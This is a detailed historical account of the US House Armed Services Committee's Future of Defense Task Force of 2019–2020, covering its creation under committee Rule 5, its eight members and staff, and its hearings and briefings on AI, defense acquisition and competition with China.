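# The House Armed Services Committee's Future of Defense Task Force, 2019–2020: Creation, Members and Work

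## How the task force was created and what it was asked to do, October 2019

The Future of Defense Task Force was a temporary group of eight members of the US House Armed Services Committee, four Democrats and four Republicans. From October 2019 to April 2020, they studied whether the American military and the laboratories and companies that support it were ready for a long technological competition with China and Russia in fields including artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, led the group together and delivered its final report in September 2020.

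### The committee and its subcommittees

The House Armed Services Committee oversees the Department of Defense and writes the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The money itself comes through the Appropriations Committee. The Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2020) lists a wide range of responsibilities, from "common defense generally" and the size of each service to scientific research for the armed forces, soldiers' homes and military cemeteries.

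The annual bill dominates the committee's calendar. Adam Smith, a Democrat from Washington State, became chairman in January 2019, after his party won the House. At the committee's first meeting, transcribed in its *Organizational Meeting for the 116th Congress* (2019), he said his two priorities were to keep the committee bipartisan and to pass the bill, which by his count it had done for 58 years in a row. Mac Thornberry of Texas, the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), endorsed both and added that he wanted to make the Pentagon work better, and that much of this meant bringing in new technologies.

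In 2019 the committee divided its detailed work among six subcommittees. Five dealt mostly with the traditional business of the armed forces: tactical air and land forces, military personnel, readiness, seapower, and strategic forces (nuclear weapons, missile defense and space). The sixth, Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities, covered cyber operations, information technology and defense science, including most of the research budgets that belong to no single service. It also covered special operations, counter-terrorism and military intelligence, so it had only part of its time for science. Its written jurisdiction did not mention AI by name. The full committee kept acquisition policy and industrial base policy for itself. Responsibility for a question such as whether the Pentagon can buy AI from a small software company was therefore split among the sixth subcommittee, the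 full committee, and whichever subcommittee oversaw the ship or aircraft that would carry the software.

### Panels and task forces under Rule 5

For subjects like this the committee's Rule 5 offers the chairman two kinds of temporary body. In the 2019 version they compared as follows.

| | Panel | Task force |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The committee chairman | The committee chairman, or a subcommittee chairman with his agreement |
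| Subject | A matter that crosses subcommittee lines | Any matter within the field of the committee or subcommittee that creates it |
| Members | In the party ratios that the majority sets | Equal numbers from each party |
| Leaders | A chairman from the majority and a ranking minority member | A chairman and a ranking minority member |
| First term | Up to six months | Up to three months |
| Renewal | Up to six more months, by the chairman alone | Three more months, with the agreement of both party leaders |
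| Power over legislation | None | None |

A task force is appointed for three months, half as long as a panel, and the minority has far more say over it. Smith could have renewed a panel on his own authority, but he needed Thornberry's written consent to extend a task force of the full committee, and the rule allows only one extension. The task force had four members from each party, so neither party could outvote the other if all members were present.

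The eight members could hold hearings, and under the committee's general rules two of them were enough to take testimony. They could close a hearing to protect classified material, after a recorded vote. They could not amend or vote on a bill, so someone had to bring any proposal of theirs into the full committee's work on the NDAA. They probably could not compel a witness to appear, because the committee's subpoena rule covers the full committee and its subcommittees but omits panels and task forces, which the neighboring rules on hearings repeatedly include. The full committee would presumably have had to deal with a reluctant witness. Rule 5 requires a panel to report to the committee, but its text on task forces covers only inquiry and testimony, so it did not require the task force's final report of September 2020.

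The House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* for the Congress of 2007–2008 already contained the same rule, including the three-month limit. Thornberry, as chairman, submitted it again in the committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services for the 115th Congress* (2017).

Jim Talent, a former Republican senator from Missouri who had earlier sat on the House committee, testified at the task force's first hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Theories of Victory* (2020). He congratulated Smith and Thornberry on setting up the task force and told its members that, in 25 years on or around the committee, "I can't think of a precedent like this." He overstated how new the procedure was. Rule 5 had been available for at least twelve years, and the committee had already used its provision for panels. A web page from Smith's time as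 ranking member, the Office of Rep. Adam Smith's *Committees*, lists a Defense Acquisition Reform Panel beside the subcommittees, and how the Pentagon buys things was also a large part of the 2019 inquiry. But under Rule 5 the majority sets a panel's party ratio, so Talent may well have been right that there was no precedent for an evenly split group with so broad a subject.

The committee adopted the current version of Rule 5 on 15 January 2025 (House Armed Services Committee, *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services*, 2026). It keeps the equal numbers, the three-month limit, the single renewal and the bar on legislative power, but no longer allows subcommittee chairs to create their own task forces.

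The subcommittees have changed more than the rule has. In February 2021, the committee replaced its Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities with two subcommittees, one for cyber and innovative technologies and one for intelligence and special operations (Defense One, 2021). There are now seven subcommittees, and the jurisdiction of the one on cyber, information technologies and innovation explicitly includes AI. The full committee still handles acquisition and industrial base policy, so an inquiry like the one in 2019 would still span more than one jurisdiction.

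### Appointment, announcement and reasons

Smith and Thornberry appointed the task force on 16 October 2019. The public learned of it on 18 October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Armed Services Committee Forms Task Force to Study Future Defense Needs*. Moulton and Banks held a roundtable with reporters on 22 October, and the task force held its first hearing a week later.

The House Armed Services Committee (2019) explained in its announcement that its leaders can create a task force on issues that cross several subcommittees or that members think deserve special attention. Rule 5 sets the first of those tests for panels rather than task forces, but the subject qualified under either test.

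The announcement departed more visibly from Rule 5 in its choice of leaders. The rule has the committee chairman choose a chairman for the task force and the ranking member choose a ranking minority member, but Smith and Thornberry named two co-chairs. Both co-chairs presided at the first hearing, and the committee's later activity report lists each as "Chair". Rule 5 does not provide for co-chairs, and the announcement did not explain the change. The change was smaller in practice than it sounds, because the parties already had equal numbers of members and Smith and Thornberry would each have picked one of the two leaders anyway. It gave Banks the title of co-chair and a share in presiding over hearings.

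Smith and Thornberry jointly said they created the task force to examine the Pentagon's strategic priorities, capabilities and operational concepts (its ideas of how forces would fight), so that the "national security innovation base" would be ready for distant threats and rising competitors. That phrase covers the government bodies, laboratories, universities and private companies whose research and products the military draws on. Smith gave no separate reason. In a press release preserved in WYRZ's *Rep. Banks Named Co-Chair of Future of Defense Task Force* (2019), Thornberry praised Banks, his choice of co-chair, for raising the alarm about the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and for proposing ways to revive the American side.

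The co-chairs gave the fullest account of the reasons for the task force at the roundtable. Their main complaint, they told Defense Daily and other outlets, was that the committee concentrated on the next 12 months, while they wanted to look 30 years out. "We don't think enough people are asking the big-picture questions," Moulton said in Marine Corps Times' *Moulton, Banks helm new Future of Defense Task Force* (2019), and he expected many people at the Pentagon to agree. He repeatedly drew a comparison with China. In Pawlyk (2019), *New Congressional Task Force Aims to Help the Pentagon Beat Rising Threats*, he credited Beijing with a plan spanning several decades, backed by investment in AI and biotechnology, and argued that the United States needs a comparable plan.

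Moulton also argued that big government contracts no longer produced new technology and that the Pentagon had not adapted. He repeated a joke from inside the Pentagon that the United States would be more competitive if only the Chinese would hack its acquisition rules and copy them. Congress had already given the Pentagon looser buying powers, but he thought officials had not really used them. If so, a longer planning horizon in Congress would not by itself solve the problem, and Moulton seems to have recognized this. He said the aim was not only to replace old weapons but also to get the Pentagon to keep asking itself hard questions.

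Banks described the task force as a chance to "take a step back and focus on meatier issues" than the annual defense bill allows. In the Washington Examiner's *‘We’ve both been downrange’* (2019), he also said he thought he and Moulton brought a fresh perspective because both were veterans of the wars after 2001. Neither man overstated what the task force could do in six months. Banks thought its report might lead to legislation, though that was not necessarily the goal, and said he and Moulton would keep promoting its ideas through the annual bill after the task force ended.

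Moulton had been without a subcommittee to lead since January 2019, when the committee dropped its Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. He had been the subcommittee's ranking member in the previous Congress, a post he took over from Jackie Speier of California, as Inside Defense reported at the time. The subcommittee could look into anything in the committee's field with the chairman's agreement, but like a task force it had no power over legislation. Of the seven Democrats who had been ranking members of subcommittees, four went on to chair the same subcommittees, two left Congress, and Moulton stayed without one to chair.

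Why the committee dropped it is less clear. Smith and Thornberry had drafted the new rules together, and the members adopted them without discussion in a half-hour meeting. Air Force Times' *Space Force skeptic will guide its fate in HASC shakeup* (2019) gave as the reason that Smith was expected to lead tougher oversight of the Trump administration himself, but this was the reporter's account, not Smith's. Moulton met Rule 5's requirement that the chairman not already run a subcommittee, and the task force could be seen as a substitute for what he had lost. But neither Smith's announcement nor Moulton's reported remarks at the roundtable connected the two events, and the sequence alone does not establish a motive.

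### The wording of the mandate

The formal mandate was a single sentence, but the committee, the co-chairs and the press gave at least five versions of it between October 2019 and December 2020. Moulton and Banks wrote the broadest version for the prologue to the final report of the Future of Defense Task Force (2020).

| Date | Source | The task | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2019 | House Armed Services Committee, announcement | Review US defense assets and capabilities, and assess whether the innovation base can meet emerging threats | No date |
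| 22 October 2019 | Charter as quoted by Marine Corps Times | The same, and "ensure long-term strategic overmatch of competitors" | "Long-term"; 30 years in Moulton's remarks |
| 29 October 2019 | Moulton's opening statement, House Armed Services Committee transcript | The same as on 22 October, with "global" competitors | 2050, "or even 2075" |
| 23 September 2020 | Prologue, Future of Defense Task Force | Evaluate the Pentagon's strategic priorities, to match national resources better to next-generation threats | 30 to 50 years |
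| 31 December 2020 | House Armed Services Committee, activity report | As in the announcement | No date |

Strategic overmatch means a lasting military advantage over any rival. Adding it made the task open-ended, because the task force would have to study how to stay ahead of every competitor for decades, not just whether the country could meet emerging threats. Marine Corps Times quoted the phrase as part of the charter, so there may have been a longer text than the one in the announcement. Banks, speaking minutes after Moulton at the first hearing, didn't mention overmatch and spoke only of emerging threats and the rise of global competitors. The needs he listed were more domestic: more American graduates in science and engineering, better research infrastructure, and fewer obstacles to adopting commercial technology.

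The time horizon also grew longer. The announcement had mentioned only "long-range" threats, without specifying a number of years. The two dates Moulton gave at the hearing were 31 and 56 years away, and he contrasted them with the annual defense bill, which in his view took the country only a few years forward.

In the prologue, the co-chairs also addressed a wider audience. They wrote that they had set out to make a roadmap for the national security community but quickly found that carrying it out would take a "whole-of-nation approach," so they described the report as "also a letter to the American people." They also made the mission more political by asking that defense budgets serve future needs and not "the political and military-industrial loyalties of the past." None of this appears in the committee's formal record. Its activity report, published three months after the task force's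 report, gives the short version of the mission from the announcement. The wider mandate was the co-chairs' interpretation of their job, and nobody on the committee seems to have objected to it.

Banks and Moulton accepted that the task force would not name weapons programs to cancel. Marine Corps Times had suggested otherwise when it introduced the task force as a body that would "take on sacred cows." A year later, in *Rising to the Challenge*, a discussion with Clark and Patt (2020) at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Banks said that friends in industry had worried at the outset that the task force would list programs to cut. He said he and Moulton had known from the beginning that naming programs "wasn't our job"; their job was to create a framework for making such decisions. Moulton added that colleagues on other Armed Services subcommittees had raised the same worry because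 they did not want to lose their own programs.

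## The eight members and their staff

The table below shows the eight members as of October 2019. The subcommittee seats come from the House Armed Services Committee's activity report. "Emerging Threats" is short for the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities, which covered cyber operations and defense science.

| Member | In the House since | Earlier career | Subcommittees |
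|---|---|---|---|
| Seth Moulton, Democrat, Massachusetts (co-chair) | January 2015 | Marine Corps officer in Iraq; business manager | Seapower; Strategic Forces |
| Susan Davis, Democrat, California | January 2001 | San Diego school board; state assembly | Military Personnel; Strategic Forces |
| Chrissy Houlahan, Democrat, Pennsylvania | January 2019 | Air Force officer and engineer; business executive | Emerging Threats; Readiness |
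| Elissa Slotkin, Democrat, Michigan | January 2019 | CIA analyst; White House, State Department and Pentagon posts | Emerging Threats; Readiness |
| Jim Banks, Republican, Indiana (co-chair) | January 2017 | Navy Reserve supply officer; state senator | Emerging Threats; Tactical Air and Land |
| Scott DesJarlais, Republican, Tennessee | January 2011 | Physician | Emerging Threats; Strategic Forces |
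| Paul Mitchell, Republican, Michigan | January 2017 | Business executive in workforce training | Military Personnel; Tactical Air and Land |
| Michael Waltz, Republican, Florida | January 2019 | Army Special Forces officer; Pentagon and White House adviser | Emerging Threats; Seapower |

### Seats and seniority

Five of the eight members (Banks, DesJarlais, Waltz, Houlahan and Slotkin) already sat on the Emerging Threats subcommittee, so the task force leaned mildly toward technology. The subcommittee had 22 of the full committee's 57 members, and a random eight would have included about three of them. Moulton was not on it. His two subcommittees dealt with ships, large aircraft, nuclear weapons and space.

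None of the eight was a subcommittee chair, a subcommittee ranking member or a vice chair. Rule 5 only partly explains this, because it bars a sitting subcommittee chairman from leading a task force but not from joining one. Smith could have appointed James Langevin of Rhode Island, who chaired Emerging Threats, and Thornberry could have appointed Elise Stefanik of New York, its senior Republican. That subcommittee held 32 meetings and hearings in 2019 and 2020, more than any other, and would have to deal with many of the task force's ideas.

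Each of the eight members held two subcommittee seats, and together they had at least two seats on each of the six subcommittees. They could raise a proposal in any subcommittee, but only as ordinary members, since none of them chaired one.

Six of them were also fairly new to the House, with less than five years there. Houlahan, Slotkin and Waltz had joined the committee only that January (Marine Corps Times, *New House Armed Services Committee sees an influx of veterans, women*, 2019), and Waltz was last on its list of Republicans. Davis, by contrast, had been in the House for 18 years and was listed directly after Smith among the committee's Democrats. She and Mitchell did not run again in 2020, so neither would be in the next Congress to promote the task force's ideas.

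Members also served on other committees. National Journal's *House Committee and Subcommittee Rosters* (2019) lists DesJarlais on the Agriculture Committee. Moulton was vice chair of the Budget Committee, according to his House office's biography. He also ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2019 and withdrew that August.

### Veterans and former officials

Four of the eight members had served in the military: Moulton, Banks, Houlahan and Waltz. Waltz had also held national security posts in the executive branch, as had Slotkin. Davis, DesJarlais and Mitchell had neither background.

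Slotkin knew the civilian side of the system best. Voteview's *SLOTKIN, Elissa (1976-)*, which reprints her entry in the official directory of Congress, lists her as a CIA analyst from 2003, with a year in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. She then spent two years on the National Security Council staff and two at the State Department. From 2011 she worked at the Pentagon, and was an acting assistant secretary of defense from 2015 to 2017. She left less than three years before the task force began, more recently than any other member who had held a senior civilian post there.

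Waltz had been a defense policy director under Defense Secretaries Donald Rumsfeld and Robert Gates, and then a counterterrorism adviser to the vice president. He fought in Afghanistan, the Middle East and Africa and received four Bronze Stars, two for valor, according to a U.S. House of Representatives biography (2026). Accounts differ on whether he was still serving in the military. *Michael Waltz*, a profile from the defense industry association NDIA, called him a retired officer in early 2019. But *Waltz, Michael, 1974-*, an entry in the archival biography database SNAC, describes him as a member of Congress "still serving" as a colonel in the Army National Guard. The second account fits better with the 26 years of service in the 2026 biography.

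Houlahan came closest to being a technologist. She had an engineering degree from Stanford and a master's in technology and policy from MIT, according to her House office's *Biography*. The National Interest's *Chrissy Houlahan* adds that she worked on air and space defense technologies at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, left active duty in 1991 and stayed in the Reserve until 2004. Her work at Hanscom was nearly three decades old by 2019. Moulton had studied physics at Harvard but, by his own account, was not good enough at it to get into a graduate program.

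None of the eight came from the software industry or had worked on AI. Slotkin and Waltz had both been policy officials and were not known for work on weapons buying, the part of the Pentagon that Moulton criticized most. The members had a good deal of experience with how the government uses force and intelligence, but they would have to rely mainly on witnesses and briefers to learn how a small company builds and sells software.

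Mitchell and Davis had experience relevant to one part of the inquiry, the supply of skilled people. Mitchell had spent much of his career in workforce training, including for the State of Michigan and Chrysler, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Paul Mitchell*. Davis had served nine years on the San Diego school board, three of them as president, before entering the state assembly, according to her U.S. House of Representatives biography.

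### What Moulton had argued before October 2019

Moulton had set out most of his case eight months before the task force existed, when he spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 12 February 2019. He argued that the country needed new weapons, new alliances and new arms control, and had to give up old weapons to pay for them. Brookings published the transcript as *A Conversation on Defense Policy with Rep. Seth Moulton* (2019).

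Moulton began with aircraft carriers. By an estimate he cited, China could buy 1,238 anti-carrier missiles for the price of one American carrier, yet the United States was spending 16 times as much on carriers as on cyber. The price comparison does not show whether those missiles could find and hit a moving ship, and Moulton said he was not completely against carriers but was arguing for balance. He thought China and Russia benefited from having less money and fewer political ties to their arms industries, because they had to look for cheap ways to defeat expensive American systems.

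Moulton said it was "unacceptable" to have no real response to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wanted much more spending on autonomous, hypersonic and cyber weapons, and on basic research and education. President Trump had just signed an executive order to promote AI, which Moulton called a step in the right direction that did very little because it committed no funds.

He cared less about the size of the defense budget than about what it bought, and said the country could be well ahead with $650 billion a year if it invested in the right things but fall behind with $750 billion if it did not. Cutting weapons was difficult because they bring jobs to congressional districts. His example was the A-10, a Cold War attack aircraft that had supported his unit in Iraq. In his first term he had backed the Air Force when it wanted to stop investing in the plane, although a General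 Electric factory in his district would have made engines for a refurbished version. He said he explained the decision to the workers there and worked hard to get the factory other contracts. Because of that effort, the episode is weaker evidence of how members behave when a cut brings their district nothing in return.

In the most unusual part of the speech, Moulton argued that a good arms control treaty can strengthen the country that proposes it. Some years earlier, when the United States was far ahead in drones, he had called for a worldwide convention to limit their spread because limits might have locked in that lead. He admitted that the idea may or may not have worked. He then applied the principle to autonomous weapons, which he called "essentially robots." He wanted the United States to help decide which of them could be used in war, and to do so before Russia or China developed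 the technology.

Moulton thought authoritarian governments had a built-in advantage in military AI, because surveillance gives them more data and they are less bound by moral limits. If so, an AI treaty could not preserve an American lead in the way he had hoped a drone treaty would. It would have to restrain rivals who might expect to gain from having no rules, and he did not explain why they would sign. The task force nevertheless went on to recommend a global treaty on AI.

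He considered Russia the more immediate threat because of its efforts to undermine Western democracies, and China the larger long-term problem because of its technology. He also wanted many more places in voluntary national service. This was an unusual topic for defense technology, but the task force's recommendations also covered it.

In his speech at Brookings, Moulton said that the country faced competition from two adversaries on a scale not seen since the approach of World War II, and risked being "leapfrogged" by them. He made the same comparison at the first hearing in October, this time naming Germany and Japan in the 1930s, according to the transcript published by the House Armed Services Committee. The co-chairs used it again in September 2020, in the prologue to the report of the Future of Defense Task Force. The comparison may be fair, but it came from Moulton rather than from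 evidence the task force gathered.

At Brookings, Moulton also mentioned new members of the Armed Services Committee whom he admired, including Slotkin and Houlahan, and said that his political action committee, Serve America, had supported them. So two of the other three Democrats on the task force already had his backing. Smith made the appointments, and it is unclear whether he consulted Moulton.

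### What Banks brought

Banks was more concerned with Chinese companies and American research. He had warned about Huawei and ZTE and had served on a Reagan Institute task force on innovation and national security. His fullest early statement on the subject is his opening speech at the first hearing, two weeks after the appointment.

In it, he said that China had advanced through rapid growth in research spending, as well as intellectual property theft, cyber intrusions and espionage. But he said "much of the challenge" was at home. He also wanted policymakers, the military and private technologists to spend more time working together, and the United States to lead in the responsible use of new technology, as an alternative to China's example.

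In their opening statements, the co-chairs agreed on the danger but emphasized different responses. Moulton put AI first in his list of technologies and described China's plan for it. Banks named hypersonics, quantum information science and 5G, but did not mention AI. He also did not bring up old weapons, the subject on which Moulton had been most outspoken. On skilled workers, Banks spoke of training more Americans in science and engineering, while Moulton at Brookings had counted immigration among the foundations of American military strength. A report could easily include both men's remedies, but the differences suggest that the co-chairs would agree more easily on what to add than on what to cut.

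### Did recent service make a difference?

Banks claimed a fresh perspective for himself and Moulton, telling the Washington Examiner that they had "both deployed recently." This was truer of Banks, who was in Afghanistan in 2014 and 2015 and was still a supply officer in the Navy Reserve, according to his House office. Moulton served four tours in Iraq, but he had been out of the Marine Corps since 2008, according to Voteview's *MOULTON, Seth (1978-)*.

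Moulton traced some of his opinions to Iraq. He said at Brookings that insurgents were beating his side on the internet while he was fighting on the ground, and that because the State Department was short of resources, he had to do diplomatic work nobody had trained him for. He also cited a 2015 visit to Eastern Europe as a congressman, when he met an Army tank commander who was training in Poland as a show of force to Russia. Moulton came away convinced that Russia's real campaign was online and political, and that the commander had no authority to move his training money into cyber.

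The A-10 dispute counts against a simple version of the claim. The congresswoman who opposed Moulton was also a veteran and had flown the plane. Service seems to have given each of them a strong view without determining which view. Her district also included a large A-10 base, so its interests supported the same position as her experience.

The task force doesn't offer much of a test either, because its three members with no military or national security background signed the same report as the other five. Both co-chairs had fought in wars against insurgents, which is limited preparation for judging a contest with China over AI or long-range missiles. But their service probably gave them a personal reason to care whether equipment and strategy suited the war being fought, and some standing to argue the point when the military disagreed.

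### The staff

The task force had no staff director of its own. The transcripts of both public hearings, including the House Armed Services Committee's *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (2022), list Laura Rauch and Eric Snelgrove as professional staff members and Rory Coleman as clerk. Professional staff members are a committee's subject specialists, who typically find witnesses, prepare members for hearings and draft text.

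Rauch joined the committee in February 2019. The activity report lists no appointment date for Snelgrove, which suggests he was already there when the new Congress began. Troy Nienberg joined on 6 January 2020, nine days before Smith and Thornberry renewed the task force, so he missed its first hearing and most of its first term.

In the final report, the co-chairs thanked eight aides, and some of the titles differ from those in the committee's records.

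| Name | Role in the final report | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Laura Rauch | Senior investigator | Committee |
| Troy Nienberg | Counsel | Committee |
| Eric Snelgrove | Professional staff member | Committee |
| Emma Morrison, Natalie de Benedetti, Rory Coleman | Clerks | Committee |
| Christine Wagner | Legislative director | Moulton's office |
| Lindsay Ratliff | Legislative director | Banks's office |

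The activity report lists Rauch and Nienberg only as professional staff members. None of these documents shows how the staff divided the work or who drafted each chapter. Wagner and Ratliff each ran the legislative work of one co-chair, so they presumably helped keep the text acceptable to both.

Committee aides had a clear advantage over personal aides in access to closed briefings. Under the committee's Rule 9, a member could, with Smith's approval, designate a personal aide with a Top Secret clearance to attend closed hearings, but the provision expressly did not cover closed briefings. Both of the task force's hearings were public, and it took most of its evidence in briefings. For anything classified, the members would have depended heavily on Rauch, Snelgrove and, from January, Nienberg.

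The co-chairs also thanked three Marine Corps and Navy officers who worked in legislative affairs for the House. Such officers commonly arrange and accompany members' official travel, and the task force traveled a lot for a body with a six-month term.

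## Six months of hearings, briefings and trips, October 2019 to April 2020

By the committee's count, the task force held 19 meetings and hearings in its six months. Two were public hearings. The other 17 were presumably closed briefings, and the committee published no transcripts of them.

### The first hearing, 29 October 2019

The task force held its first hearing on 29 October 2019, according to the transcript and the House Armed Services Committee's list of publications. In its activity report, the committee mistakenly dated the hearing to 9 October, a week before the task force existed.

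The session lasted an hour and a half and had two witnesses. Michèle Flournoy had run the Pentagon's policy office under President Obama and later co-founded a consulting firm, WestExec Advisors. Jim Talent, the former senator, testified as co-chair of a task force at the Reagan Institute in Washington that was finishing its own study of the national security innovation base.

Flournoy thought China would probably overtake the United States in several important military areas if nothing changed. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, she thought the risk of war by miscalculation would be greatest in the next ten years, when Washington would have announced its future force but not yet bought all of it.

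Part of Flournoy's remedy was to buy fewer legacy platforms, the existing types of ship, aircraft and vehicle that are costly to keep. She wanted the defense secretary to look for the "knee in the curve" in every major program. This is the point at which buying one more carrier or fighter adds less than spending the same money on those the service already has, for example on longer range, better defenses or protection against hacking. This is a more modest question than whether carriers are obsolete, but answering it requires knowing how the carriers would fight, and Flournoy said the services were still developing those concepts.

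Flournoy also wanted to help small companies across the "valley of death", the gap between a successful prototype and a program of record (a weapon or system with its own continuing line in the defense budget). Her example was a company that had won the military's prototype contests in fiscal year 2019 with an AI-enabled quadcopter. It could expect a program of record in 2021 but needed $10 million to $20 million to survive until then, and no part of the defense budget could fund it in 2020. She proposed flexible bridging funds that the services would award competitively.

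Mitchell asked whether the government could invest alongside venture capitalists instead of just sending money. Flournoy thought a market would work better. She said investors would respond far more to a Pentagon commitment to spend $10 billion on AI over five years than to a $10 million stake in one company.

Flournoy and Talent differed slightly on AI principles when Moulton asked how policy could keep up with technology. Flournoy wanted policy and technology to develop side by side, and praised the AI principles drafted by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. She thought they would help the Pentagon explain to technology companies what it would and would not do. Talent wanted the military to decide first how it meant to operate, because it is hard to foresee the right limits on an activity nobody has defined.

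Houlahan wrote in a follow-up question that she understood the Pentagon was looking to hire a single AI ethicist, which seemed too few to her, and asked what else it should do. Flournoy endorsed the board's principles, under which AI systems should be reliable, equitable, traceable and governable, and recommended working with industry on them. She didn't say whether one ethicist was enough or how to check that a system met the principles. This exchange was the fullest discussion of AI ethics at either hearing.

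Talent's most distinctive advice came from Australian officials who had briefed his group: "build higher fences but around fewer things." The government would strictly protect vital technologies and leave companies and universities free to collaborate on most of the rest. He saw little sense in stopping Americans from sharing what a rival could get elsewhere, and expected the United States to gain more from inventing new technology than from guarding what it had. Waltz was more worried about theft. He said the law required researchers with National Science Foundation grants to publish their results, and he did not want taxpayers to keep paying for work that China then took. He too wanted to keep universities open, so the two disagreed mostly about which research to restrict, and neither listed the technologies he would protect.

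Talent also asked the members to tolerate failure. Officials were afraid that a bad investment would end their careers or land them in front of a congressional committee. If all their experiments succeeded over the next five or ten years, he said, they were probably not experimenting enough. Flournoy cited the Navy as an encouraging example because it had just given its acquisition award to someone whose project failed but taught the service something useful. She complained, though, that some in Congress made experiments hard to start. When the Navy asked for a few underwater drones to learn how to use them, certain committees would refuse the money until the Navy could explain how it would use them.

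The members repeatedly asked what to cut. Moulton asked for examples of waste. Mitchell asked, "which ones? Where do we start?" and suggested continuing in a classified setting. Waltz suggested some candidates, including the 12-carrier fleet, parachute assaults and amphibious landings in the style of the Korean War. Flournoy pointed to the head of the Marine Corps, who had said he would give up some traditional purchases to pay for new technology, but she named no program. In her written reply to Waltz, she said she was not sure she could give a short answer, and that the services first had to develop and test their ideas of how to fight. She may well have been right that this had to come first, but the members had even less reason than she did to name a program on the record, because they had congressional districts to protect.

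DesJarlais also failed to get a number when he asked the witnesses to rate China and Russia, at that time and ten years earlier, on a scale where the American military was a ten. They replied that neither country matched the United States overall, but that both had built forces well suited to fighting near home.

### The Wednesday briefings

The members received classified briefings every Wednesday that the House was in session. The activity report mentions AI, biosecurity, emerging technologies and the innovation base among the subjects. In February, Banks also named autonomous systems, cyber and hypersonics, and said the group had looked at how all of these would work together in a future conflict.

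In its final report, the Future of Defense Task Force named 24 briefers, who can be grouped by institution as follows.

| Institution | Briefers |
|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense and Pentagon-wide offices | Jim Baker (Office of Net Assessment); Michael Brown (Defense Innovation Unit); Matthew Cummings (intelligence); Christopher Johnstone (South and Southeast Asia); **Lt. Gen. John Shanahan (Joint Artificial Intelligence Center)** |
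| Joint Staff | Rear Adm. Jeffrey Anderson; Col. Charles Del Pizzo |
| Air Force | Andrew Cox (space security); Lt. Gen. Clinton Hinote (future warfare); Will Roper (acquisition); Col. Timothy West (research laboratory) |
| Navy | Scott Bray (intelligence); Rear Adm. David Hahn (research) |
| National Defense University | Diane DiEuliis |
| Sandia National Laboratories | Dennis Helmich |
| Congressional Research Service | Amy Woolf (nuclear weapons policy) |
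| RAND Corporation | David Ochmanek; Joel Predd |
| Universities | **Elsa Kania (Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology)**; Theresa Mayer (Purdue) |
| Companies and a nonprofit | Robert Bakos (Innoveering); Jason Kelly (Ginkgo Bioworks); Tom Nelson (BMNT); Alex Gallo (The Common Mission Project) |

Fourteen of the 24 worked for the Defense Department. The two in bold are the most obvious sources on AI. Shanahan ran the office that was supposed to spread AI across the military, and Kania was known for her research on how the Chinese military hoped to use it. Others, such as Brown and Roper, probably discussed AI too, but the list gives only their posts, not the topics they covered.

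A 25th person may also have briefed the task force. A second job title, senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, appears under Cox's entry without a name.

The published record does not give the dates of the briefings, the names of the members who attended, or what anyone said. It also does not make clear whether briefers from companies and universities spoke at classified sessions or separate ones. The final report's footnotes add little. Those in the chapter on how the military plans to fight cite the first hearing, RAND studies, official documents and news articles, but none of the briefings. The record therefore does not show whether Shanahan, for instance, asked for any of the AI measures the task force later recommended.

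### Renewal and the second hearing, 5 February 2020

Smith and Thornberry renewed the task force on 15 January 2020, just before its first three months ran out. Three weeks later it held its second hearing, on how to bring more private technology into the military. All three witnesses had moved from government to industry. Eric Fanning, a former Army secretary, led the Aerospace Industries Association, the trade group for aerospace and defense manufacturers. Raj Shah had run the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and now chaired Arceo.ai, a company he had co-founded. Chris Brose had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain and was chief strategy officer of Anduril, a young defense technology company.

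Shah's main complaint was that the Pentagon spent too little on start-ups and AI research. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, he testified that it spent less than $500 million a year with start-ups backed by venture capital and less than $1 billion on "true AI research". He put this at half a percent of the $243 billion budget for procurement and research, and called it "quite literally a rounding error". His two upper limits add up to about 0.6 percent, so the arithmetic is roughly right, though he did not explain what counted as true AI research.

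He recommended a tenfold increase in spending on the efforts that were succeeding, not in the whole AI research budget. The efforts he named were the Defense Innovation Unit, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Air Force's Pitch Day, an event for start-ups seeking contracts. The increase would have raised the Defense Innovation Unit's budget from $41 million, by Moulton's figure, to about $410 million.

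Moulton compared that $41 million with the first budget of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, worth $4.5 billion in today's money, and asked whether the country was making a big mistake. The comparison does not show what the right amount would be, because DARPA pays for new research while the Defense Innovation Unit mostly looks for products that companies are already developing. Shah, who used to run the unit, replied that each public dollar brought in five to ten dollars of private investment, but he gave no source for this at the hearing.

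Brose said that when he worked for the Senate committee, he could not have told anyone how many of these organizations' projects had reached the forces. He wanted a summary of each organization's record, like a baseball card, and more money for those that did best. Without those figures, Congress would have had trouble knowing which efforts deserved ten times the money, but the task force still put the tenfold increase into its final report.

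Brose blamed incentives for the shortage of new companies. There had been 107 major defense firms when the Cold War ended and five by the end of the 1990s. Of the new companies that sought government work between 2001 and 2016, he said, nearly 80 percent were gone after ten years. The Pentagon gave out many small contracts that led to nothing further, but young companies most need steady revenue. He advised testing competing products in realistic conditions, choosing winners and buying a lot of them. He also said that winning a program of record should not be like "getting tenure at a university" and that newcomers should get a regular chance to displace the holder.

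Moulton asked how the government could make big bets without acting like a venture capitalist, which Brose had warned against. Brose said it should bet only on products that had succeeded in trials. Shah agreed that contracts mattered most but wanted the Pentagon to get involved earlier, while a company was still deciding what to build. He described a firm that predicted when parts would fail in oil refineries and similar systems. His office had asked it to try this on a military aircraft, the E-3 Sentry, and the firm had just won a program of record worth close to $100 million. Shah doubted the firm would have built the right technology if the Pentagon had waited.

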